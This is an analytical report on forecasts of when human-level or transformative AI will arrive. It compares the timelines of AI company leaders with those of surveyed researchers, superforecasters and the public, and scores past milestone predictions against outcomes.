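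None of this shows that the leaders are insincere. Amodei made his September remarks while calling for his own industry to slow down, which would be an unusual way to attract investors. But even honest statements form a biased sample if people make them mainly when they have something to announce. An executive who privately adds a year to his forecast has little reason to announce it, whereas a survey would record the change.

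### Shane Legg's distribution

In a 2011 exchange on the online forum LessWrong, Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, forecast when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He gave a 10% chance by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

In December 2011 Legg described his forecast on his blog as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025, and wrote that he was leaving it unchanged from previous years. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time has a long late tail. The mean and mode determine the rest of the distribution. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the mode is e^(μ−σ²) and the mean is e^(μ+σ²/2). Counting from 2011, the mode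 is 14 years and the mean is 17. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 17/14, so σ is about 0.36, and the median wait, e^μ, is about 16 years.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong answers, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Log-normal curve, December 2011 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

The two versions of Legg's forecast agree about the middle of the distribution but differ by 14 years at the late end. Legg probably thought harder about the middle than about the tails, as most people do. A single best guess can also be ambiguous, since the curve has a mode of 2025, a median of 2027 and a mean of 2028.

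In October 2023 he told Patel that he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He repeated the figure in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast, for what he called "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

However, keeping the same date for so long implies a change in belief. A straight line between Legg's 2011 answers for 2018 and 2028 puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2025 at 38%. AGI had not arrived by then, in his view. Someone who had learned nothing else since 2011 would have to remove that 38% and rescale what was left, which makes the chance of arrival by 2028 (50 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 19%. The median would have moved to about 2038, or about 2030 on the narrower log-normal curve. Legg still said 50%, so on the LessWrong figures his odds were about four times what they would have been if he had learned only that AGI had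 not arrived. The progress he saw in those years may well justify the difference, and the looser 2025 milestone could account for part of it.

Legg's forecast will be hard to score, because a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then. He joked about this in 2023, predicting that in 2029 people would tell him he had been wrong. His forecast is still more useful than the other leaders' because he attached probabilities to several years and left them in public, where others can check them against each other.

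### Disagreement among insiders

In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis discussed their timelines together at Davos. Amodei stood by his earlier prediction of a model with Nobel-level ability in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and did not think it would be far wrong. He expected AI that writes code and does AI research to speed up the development of its successors. Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics would be easier to automate, because a computer can check the answers. He argued that testing an idea in the natural sciences often requires an experiment, and that AI still struggled to come up with good questions and hypotheses. They disagreed mainly about how far success in subjects with checkable answers would carry over to other subjects. Hassabis has since moved a good deal closer to Amodei's position.

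Several prominent researchers who have worked at these companies expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said the AI agents of the time could not use computers well enough, handled too few kinds of input and could not keep learning from experience. Their computer use, at least, has since improved. Fried reports that OpenAI built Astra to work directly inside software, where it can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return. Karpathy's estimate is over a year old, and he may have revised it.

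In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, estimated that a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman was five to twenty years away. He gave this range because AI models generalise much worse than people do, and he expected that fixing this would take new research ideas, not just more computing power. LeCun had gone further while still at Meta, arguing that language models would never reach human-level intelligence and that researchers needed a different design. He qualified his estimate of "several years if not a decade" by saying that the distribution had a long tail and that things in AI almost always take longer than expected.

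Sutskever and LeCun have since founded companies to pursue other approaches, so they too have a financial interest in what people believe. An investor who thinks existing methods will produce AGI by 2028 has little reason to fund an alternative that needs ten years.

People within the same company also disagree, and differences in access to unreleased models cannot explain this. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A chief executive's forecast may therefore not reflect what the company's researchers believe.

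## How large is the gap between developers and outsiders, and what explains it?

Developers' dates for human-level AI are a year or two earlier than those of Metaculus users, and nearly three decades earlier than those of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP. The table below gives developers' dates first and other people's after them. It includes one new group: 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who answered a survey in February 2026 for the Summit on Existential Security. (Some people in that field work at AI companies, so this group may not consist entirely of outsiders.)

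| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | About 50% within one to three years |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The same | Best guess of late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg, December 2025 | The kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
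| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to take over AI research | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | Long Turing test, exam questions, programming and assembling a model car | Median of November 2030 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AGI, with a lower bar than "every task" | Half of the individual medians between about 2032 and 2037 |
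| ESPAI researchers, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | Median of 2047 |
| ESPAI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | Median of 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Affordable product that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of about 2057 (2050 if it comes before 2100) |

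Only a few of these dates can be compared. Lifland and colleagues and OpenAI both predict when AI research will be automated. Lifland and colleagues, the outsiders, give the earlier date, although they set the higher bar. Hassabis's October estimate and the Metaculus median are both for human-level ability in many fields, and they differ by one or two years.

Hassabis's January forecast and LEAP's also cover fairly similar subjects and were made only a few months apart. He gave a 50% chance by the end of the decade. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039, so their chance by 2030 must be lower. The gap for 2030 is therefore more than 30 percentage points, though some of it comes from LEAP's stricter definition.

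Amodei's forecast is not comparable with the researchers' 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). His "powerful AI" does not have to do every physical task, as HLMI must, and the researchers gave their date more than two years before he gave his. No developer has forecast anything close to full automation of labor (FAOL).

Outsiders disagree with each other far more than developers disagree with the nearest outsiders. The middle half of the AI safety leaders' median dates spans about five years, while the middle half of ESPAI respondents' median dates for full automation runs from around 2045 to some time after 2120. Forecasters can have similar median dates and still each be very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence, published in January 2026, ran from 2028 to 2165.

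### The same question for both sides

Sacher and colleagues avoided the problem of definitions by asking Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. For each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, they asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and only 39% of US adults expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

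*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes two large but very different samples. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. People volunteer for such panels, so a response rate would mean little. Anthropic polled its staff over four days, and 1,334 people from all departments answered. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. If only half the staff had answered, and the other half had thought exactly like the public, the company-wide figure would still be 65%.

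The public could also answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out. The public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery would be 31% if they were all counted as sceptics and 52% if they were all counted as believers. Staff could not answer "don't know", though they could skip questions.

Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, and the public's figure rose from 39% to 44%.

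The two groups were just as far apart about their own jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work. On average, staff put the share at 75% and US workers put it at 28%. Sacher and colleagues then used an economic model to calculate the US growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Zhou (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that the economy would double every four and a half years at the higher rate.

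The staff's figure for the United States is above 15%, a growth rate that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought the world economy was very unlikely to reach by 2070. But nobody asked staff for a growth forecast, and many of them might reject this figure if they saw it.

This survey compares one company's employees with the general public, so it can't show how much developers differ from outside experts. ESPAI's comparison of industry with academia can't either, because its industry category is too broad. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts work at large AI developers or chipmakers. Even if those 20 gave the earliest dates on the panel, removing them would move the median only to the current 53rd percentile. LEAP's expert median is in effect an outside forecast, and the panel has too few insiders to produce a reliable insider forecast.

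### Private information

Developers might expect transformative AI sooner because they have seen models that outsiders have not. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. People who work with these models know something about AI in 2027 that outsiders will only learn later.

One example of this advantage came to light in November 2026. On 10 November, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that a long-running academic study had concluded that scaling, the practice of training models with ever more computing power and data, is hitting its limits. Twelve days later OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation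 that tests what AI systems can do, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, when standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI's researchers could have seen this for most of a year before the academics had any way of knowing about it.

However, inside information does not all support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline that same month, presumably on other evidence. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, another DeepMind leader, called AI's help in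 building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

A head start of a year or so also can't explain a disagreement of decades. If information were the main cause, outsiders would reach the developers' view once they had seen the same models. By spring 2026 the public had almost certainly used better models than any Amodei had seen when he made his two-to-three-year prediction in January 2025, and LEAP's experts still put AGI around mid-century. Legg's case is even clearer, since he already gave 2028 as his median in 2011, when there were no large language models for him to have inside information about.

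Outsiders are moving toward the developers' view, but slowly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where 8 is a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between these two groups roughly halved in nine months, which is consistent with the idea that shared evidence makes views converge. Most individual ratings changed little, though, with 74% of participants staying within a point of their first answer.

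The Anthropic survey gives a further reason for doubt. Staff who were drawing on secret knowledge of stronger models should have rated current AI well above the public's rating, and on the whole they did not. (They may have been thinking only of released models.)

Staff do have far more experience of using AI intensively. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Individual employees' output rose when they adopted new AI tools. In the expectations survey, 59% of staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Park reports that beliefs about time saved contributed more than any other factor to the difference in implied growth.

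This experience is evidence, but it comes from an unusual workplace. Much of Anthropic's work is writing software, which AI does well and a computer can check, and its employees have reorganised their work around the company's own product. It is unclear how much of that a hospital or a building firm could copy. Even at Anthropic, people have become the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and Zhou adds that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a human reply. These findings could reasonably make an insider more cautious about how quickly the rest of the economy will change.

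More openness from companies would help show how much private information matters. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies track, in a standard format, how much AI speeds up their research. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to share the results because of competition and possible consequences for regulation and reputation.

### Selection

People who expect AI to soon change the world have a good reason to work on it. Anthropic's staff might therefore have believed this before they were hired, in which case their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right.

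For selection to explain the whole difference, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who don't. In the survey figures, the odds of expecting such a discovery are 39 to 61 (about 0.64) among US adults and 91 to 9 (about 10) among Anthropic staff.

Anthropic does not hire at random from the adult population, so the difference needed may be smaller than that. Suppose that 70% of people with the right skills already expected such a discovery. Believers among them would then need to be only about four times as likely as sceptics to join. That is easy to imagine at a company whose founders built it around the dangers of advanced AI. The 70% is invented, and a survey of qualified people who work elsewhere would provide the real figure.

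The AI safety leaders gave much earlier dates than ESPAI's researchers, and they too belong to a community that people join partly because they think powerful AI may be near. Their definition of AGI was easier to meet, requiring closer to 90% of tasks than all of them, and they answered more than two years later, but these differences probably don't explain all of such a large gap. The safety leaders have also spent much more time on the subject than most AI researchers, so their early dates may come from knowledge as well as selection.

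Belief may be becoming a less important reason for joining. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in August that Amodei worried people were coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and job candidates are now asked bluntly about money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce in which true believers and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, work alongside people hoping to profit from the company's share sale. If newer employees turned out to expect powerful AI as early as the founding generation did, selection by belief would seem a less important cause of the gap between developers and outsiders.

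A company could easily separate selection from information by asking new employees on their first day, and again a year later, when they expect transformative AI to arrive. A gap already present on the first day would point to selection or to what they had learned elsewhere. A gap that opened during the year must have come from something inside the company, though that could just as easily be social pressure as better evidence.

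### Incentives

Predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon helps a company raise money for data centres and recruit people who want to take part in something historic. It also makes employees who own shares richer if investors believe the prediction. Anthropic published the expectations survey on 16 October 2026. Less than four weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, it began a roadshow to present its proposed share sale to investors.

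The timing is a reason to ask why a company publishes a result, but it doesn't explain the employees' answers. They answered an internal poll in August, and one person's reply would have had no noticeable effect on the share price. Incentives could explain why a chief executive who privately thinks ten years would say "two years" on stage. They are a much weaker explanation for why 91% of staff agreed on a Nobel-level discovery. At Anthropic, at least, leaders' public optimism seems close to what people in the company believe.

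Interests can also shape beliefs without anyone being dishonest. People like to think their work is important and their shares will be valuable, and they tend to examine welcome conclusions less closely. This bias is harder to rule out than lying, because those affected would sincerely report early dates in any poll.

Some employees have spoken against their financial interests. Axios found many at Anthropic and OpenAI who no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and some who thought training should stop. Investors can take a warning that a model is dangerously capable as evidence that it is capable, but an employee who only wanted a higher share price would not call for training to stop two weeks after the roadshow began.

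Financial stakes can make a forecast more informative. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a useful signal because investors will lose a great deal if they are wrong. That argument works better for a company's spending than for its statements, since a company that builds a data centre loses money if powerful AI comes late but risks almost nothing by saying it will come early. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about.

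By Todd's count, company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the last 18 months. If incentives were badly distorting developers' forecasts, those forecasts should have been much too early.

### Different models of the world

People can also disagree about AI because they expect different consequences from the same advance. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot to find out how much this matters. They asked 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters the same questions about what would follow if AI reached a certain level.

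The main question was about growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and better methods. This growth is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computing power to match a newer model while still using the older model's methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times as fast.

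| Median answer | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Most of the disagreement about the speed of AI research disappeared when both groups assumed that AI could beat people at month-long research projects. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, while the experts hardly changed theirs. Success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would not have had this effect, because many participants already expected AI to reach top scores on it by 2027. The groups would have disagreed again if specialists had reached a consensus that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought such a consensus would make a threefold acceleration more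 likely than not, but some superforecasters were far more sceptical.

The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The groups' medians on these events differed by a factor of more than 36, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

The superforecasters and the experts disagree mostly about what acceleration would do to the world, and much less about whether it will happen. Someone who held the superforecasters' median beliefs would give acceleration an 8% chance and an extreme event less than 0.5%. Even if such an event could happen only with acceleration, its chance given acceleration would be at most 0.5/8, or 6.25%. If she then accepted the experts' 20% for acceleration, her chance of an extreme event would rise to at most 0.20 × 6.25%, or 1.25%, far below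 the experts' 18%.

The participants' written reasons support this reading. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether such an acceleration implied AGI. Those who thought it did still expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent the extreme outcomes.

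METR calls these results suggestive only. There were 18 participants, some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and a few participants seem to have understood the questions differently from the rest. The experts were not a sample of company employees or of AI researchers in general. The pilot shows that careful people can still disagree widely when they assume the same technical progress, but it doesn't show that this explains the gap between developers and outsiders.

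The Anthropic survey even suggests that they may not, because Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public linked AI's progress in their own jobs to unemployment in much the same way. But most people can reason about unemployment from experience, while energy use has never doubled in one year, which leaves much more room for disagreement about such a doubling.

Disagreement about AI's consequences matters a great deal for forecasts of transformative AI, which arrives only when society has changed, though it should matter little for a milestone defined by ability, such as Hassabis's AGI. A developer and a superforecaster who both expected human-level AI in 2030 could still give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart, and no benchmark result would resolve that difference.

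## How have AI researchers' predictions of single milestones turned out?

The organisers of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) ask researchers about human-level AI and also when AI will manage particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The list had 32 tasks in 2022 and 39 in 2023. AI has now done many of them, so we can compare some of the forecasts with what happened.

How the predictions compare with outcomes depends on what counts as reaching a milestone. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible once a leading lab could, in under a year, build an AI that does it. By that definition, a task can be feasible even if no one has built such an AI or ever will.

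### Two ways to keep score

The simplest score is the gap between the median forecast year and the year AI reached the milestone. It works only for milestones already reached, which makes forecasters look too pessimistic about AI.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 tasks a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and each remaining task has the same chance of arriving every year. After five years, about six of the 20 will have arrived. All six will be at least five years ahead of her median date, and none of the others can be late yet. Anyone who scores only those six will wrongly conclude that she badly underestimated progress.

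To avoid this bias, a scorer can choose milestones by their forecast date. She can take every milestone whose median year has passed and check whether about half arrived by that year, as they should have. For milestones not yet due, she can compare the number that have arrived with the number the forecasts implied would have arrived by now.

### The 2016 forecasts

In 2023 the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 forecasts with what AI had achieved and judged them "just right". Researchers had predicted dates that were too late for six milestones and too early for six others. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and it had not.

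| Milestone | 2016 median | Reached by 2023? | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | In 2021 | 5 years early |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | In 2022 | 4 years early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | In 2023 | None |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | In 2019 | None |
| Answer easily googled questions better than an expert | 2021 | In 2022 | 1 year late |
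| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | No | At least 1 year late |
| Fold laundry | 2021–2022 | No | At least 1 year late |
| Beat the best *StarCraft* players | 2020 | No | At least 3 years late |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | No | At least 3 years late |

Alexander graded the list himself, relying on three judges for some milestones, and calls the job "hard and subjective". All three judges agreed, for example, that the program Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, when it beat a group of players that included a World Series of Poker champion.

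Other grades are easier to dispute. His list describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", but the full wording that Grace and colleagues published requires only the quality and speed of a median clothing-store employee. Another grade seems too lenient. He counts AI as able since 2022 to explain a machine's moves in a computer game, but the full question requires a concise and complete explanation for *any* game that a machine plays well, and it is doubtful that the chatbots of that year could provide one.

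His tables are also inconsistent. He lists transcribing accented speech and rebuilding a 3D scene from a video as achieved in the table for the 2016 forecasts, but as not achieved in the table for the 2022 forecasts. Both tasks are among the six he scored as early, so only four were early under the stricter grading.

He also recorded what AI had done, while the researchers had forecast when a leading lab could reach each milestone with a year's work. No lab had much reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*, for example, so his scoring makes some milestones look later than they were under the survey's definition.

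Despite these problems, his verdict holds under a fairer count. In his table, 11 milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier. Only two had arrived by their date, but three more arrived within a year after it, so a lab could have been within a year of achieving them on that date. Counting those three, five of the 11 forecasts were met, close to the half expected if the forecasts were good.

The milestones with later dates were also arriving at about the predicted rate. Fifteen of the 32 had a median forecast of 2026, ten years after the survey. If each milestone's chance of arriving was the same every year, about six should have arrived by 2023, and six had, or four under the stricter grading.

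The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated but had poor resolution, meaning they did little to separate tasks that AI would soon master from those it would not. Researchers gave the same answer of ten years for fifteen tasks, including writing Python, assembling Lego and composing a hit song.

### The surprise of 2022 and 2023

The organisers repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were much worse. By Alexander's figures, 27 of the 32 median dates had moved later since 2016, typically by about three years. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters put human-level AI about thirty years away whatever the current year. If people answer with a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, their accuracy will depend on when they are asked. In 2016, for example, "about seven years" happened to be right for the history essay.

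ChatGPT came out a few months after the 2022 survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Researchers also gave future dates for things AI could already do. For example, they expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2027, although Pluribus had done so in 2019. Alexander acknowledges that questions about past achievements may have confused people, so the five ChatGPT milestones are better evidence of how well researchers forecast.

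He counts nine milestones from the 2022 list that came early and none that came late. No milestone could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median date on the list was 2024. But the number that arrived so soon does count against the researchers' forecasts. They gave eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. Excluding three that AI had reached before the survey, 29 milestones were still open, and six of those arrived within about a year. Even if each had had a 10% chance, we would expect only about three.

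But ChatGPT accounted for five of the six, so these misses are not independent.

Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist, also reviewed past predictions and concluded that language models had surprised nearly everyone. They added evidence from benchmarks, which leave less room for argument over whether AI has succeeded. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI's benchmark scores for June 2022.

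| Benchmark | Best score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school mathematics competitions) | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, and he believed most of his colleagues were more pessimistic than he was. A year later, he forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023 much more accurately. The results fell near the middle of the range he expected, at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th of his MMLU forecast.

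That record is encouraging, but it is only one professor's. Cotra and Piper found no similar advance predictions by other researchers, and for the rest of the field they relied on ESPAI and on what people said afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

Cotra and Piper agree with Alexander that the 2016 forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but they noticed that the errors depended on the kind of task. Progress was slower than researchers had expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. The 2016 forecasts were balanced overall partly because these errors offset each other.

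### Mathematics

Researchers have made their largest errors about mathematics. They expected AI to need decades for work that it did in 2026.

| Survey | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | What happened | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2026, at least for the proofs | About 40 years |
| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam student competition | 2051 | 2026 at the latest | At least 25 years |
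| 2022 | Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2037 | 2026, at least for the proofs | About 11 years |
| 2022 | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2027 | 2026 at the latest | At least 1 year |
| 2023 | Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | 2026, at least for the proofs | About 19 years |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing open problem | 2050 | 2026 | About 24 years |
| 2024 | Solve a long-standing open problem | About 2054 | 2026 | About 28 years |

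The 2016 and 2022 dates are Alexander's medians, while those for 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, who averaged everyone's curves. The apparent delay for theorems between 2022 and 2023, from 2037 to 2045, is therefore probably a difference in method. When Grace and colleagues compared answers in the same format, they found almost no change. (The Putnam outcome in the table is an inference: a lab whose AI can solve famous research problems could presumably match the best students within a year.)

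Todd reports a date of about 2054 from the December 2024 survey. Twenty-one months after that survey, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The problem was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

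In November AI proved a second one, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists both among the long-standing problems that people have resolved with substantial help from AI.

The word "help" could matter because the survey asked about an AI that solves such a problem "without more input from humans". Several mathematicians coordinated the Navier–Stokes agents, and a strict judge might count that as input, although Daily Baltic adds that they did not contribute as experts in the subject. But any long-standing problem counted, not only the Millennium ones, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. A strict reading might therefore move the date by some months, which is little compared with a miss of 28 years.

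The theorem milestone is less clear-cut. In full, it requires AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, and also to come up with them. People had posed the famous problems that AI solved this year. Brune and van Erven write that AI now produces research-level proofs at a speed and cost that would have seemed implausible a few years ago, so it has at least met the part about proofs.

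If the 2024 forecast about open problems implied an equal chance of success every year, it gave about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. Anyone who forecasts dozens of tasks should expect an occasional 4% event. Singling out this one because it happened would repeat the mistake of scoring only the milestones that have been reached.

A fairer test starts from the forecasts. In 2023 researchers expected six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years:

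- solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27 years);
- proving publishable theorems (22 years);
- carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a paper on it (19 years);
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years);
- replicating a published machine-learning study (12 years);
- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years).

If the chance was the same every year, those figures imply that an average of 0.7 of the six milestones should have arrived within three years. At least one has, and arguably two. That number is only mildly surprising, but researchers had expected those two to come last of all 39 milestones. They had even expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do either. Alexander found that researchers also predicted the order poorly in the 2022 survey, where the order in which they expected AI to master tasks had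 a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, researchers' predicted date for open problems moved from 2050 to about 2054, so the expected wait grew from 27 years to about 30. This comparison assumes that the organisers calculated both dates in the same way.

Few others did much better. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, though that question also counted cases where AI only gave substantial help. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of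 AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Games, robots and research

The evidence that physical tasks have come later than predicted is weaker than usually claimed. In 2016, researchers forecast when AI would be able to do three tasks that need a robot: folding laundry, assembling any Lego set and beating the best human runners over five kilometres. Only laundry was due by 2023, when Alexander, Cotra and Piper graded the forecasts. The median date for both Lego and the race was 2026, so their grades can't show whether researchers were wrong about those two tasks.

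Researchers became more cautious about robots between 2016 and 2022. Their forecast for laundry moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2027, and their forecast for the race moved from 2026 to 2032. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but an earlier date for AI researchers. The median forecast for house wiring is 2040, which is still many years away.

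Most of the questions about games that AI failed to master on time restricted how the AI could learn or play. For example, it had to beat beginners at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, or beat the best *StarCraft* players while seeing only a video of the screen. Developers couldn't meet a limit on practice by giving the system more practice, whereas the questions about essays and programming set no limit on how much text a model could learn from. So researchers may have overestimated how quickly AI would learn from little experience, rather than how well it would play. Lack of interest may also explain some of the delay, since a company earns nothing by beating people at *Angry Birds*.

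Several forecasts about programming and AI research also look too late, though by less. In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, and at least a 50% chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so it can almost certainly do both. These forecasts can be too late by at most five years, because researchers expected the tasks within five years, while a forecast that put a task 27 years away could be wrong by far more.

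AI may also already be able to replicate a machine-learning study, a milestone with a median forecast of 2035. The AI research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 can carry out well-defined research tasks, but it works under human direction, whereas the milestone allows no human input after the initial instructions.

Because of these differences between tasks, no simple correction would fix the researchers' dates. Moving every forecast ten years earlier would have improved the ones about mathematics, but it would have made the one about laundry-folding robots less accurate by moving it to 2011 or 2012.

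## How accurate have superforecasters, panels and online crowds been about AI?

Superforecasters and users of forecasting sites regularly predict test scores, company revenues and competition results a year or two ahead, and many of those deadlines have passed. Since 2021 they have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, though some of them overestimated how well it would do on a well-known coding test. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

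### Early contests

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest. Forecasts were again too low in the follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while the superforecasters, who took part through the site Hypermind, gave the forecasts furthest below the results. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

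*The AI Risk Spectrum* instead reports that experts were less accurate than the forecasters. The two accounts may refer to different years. In 2021, Steinhardt had expected even less progress on the MATH benchmark than the superforecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues had too. Neither ranking is very reliable, because so few benchmarks are involved.

A larger test began in 2019, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. An Open Philanthropy analyst checked where each true value fell within the crowd's predicted distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of the true values should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on.

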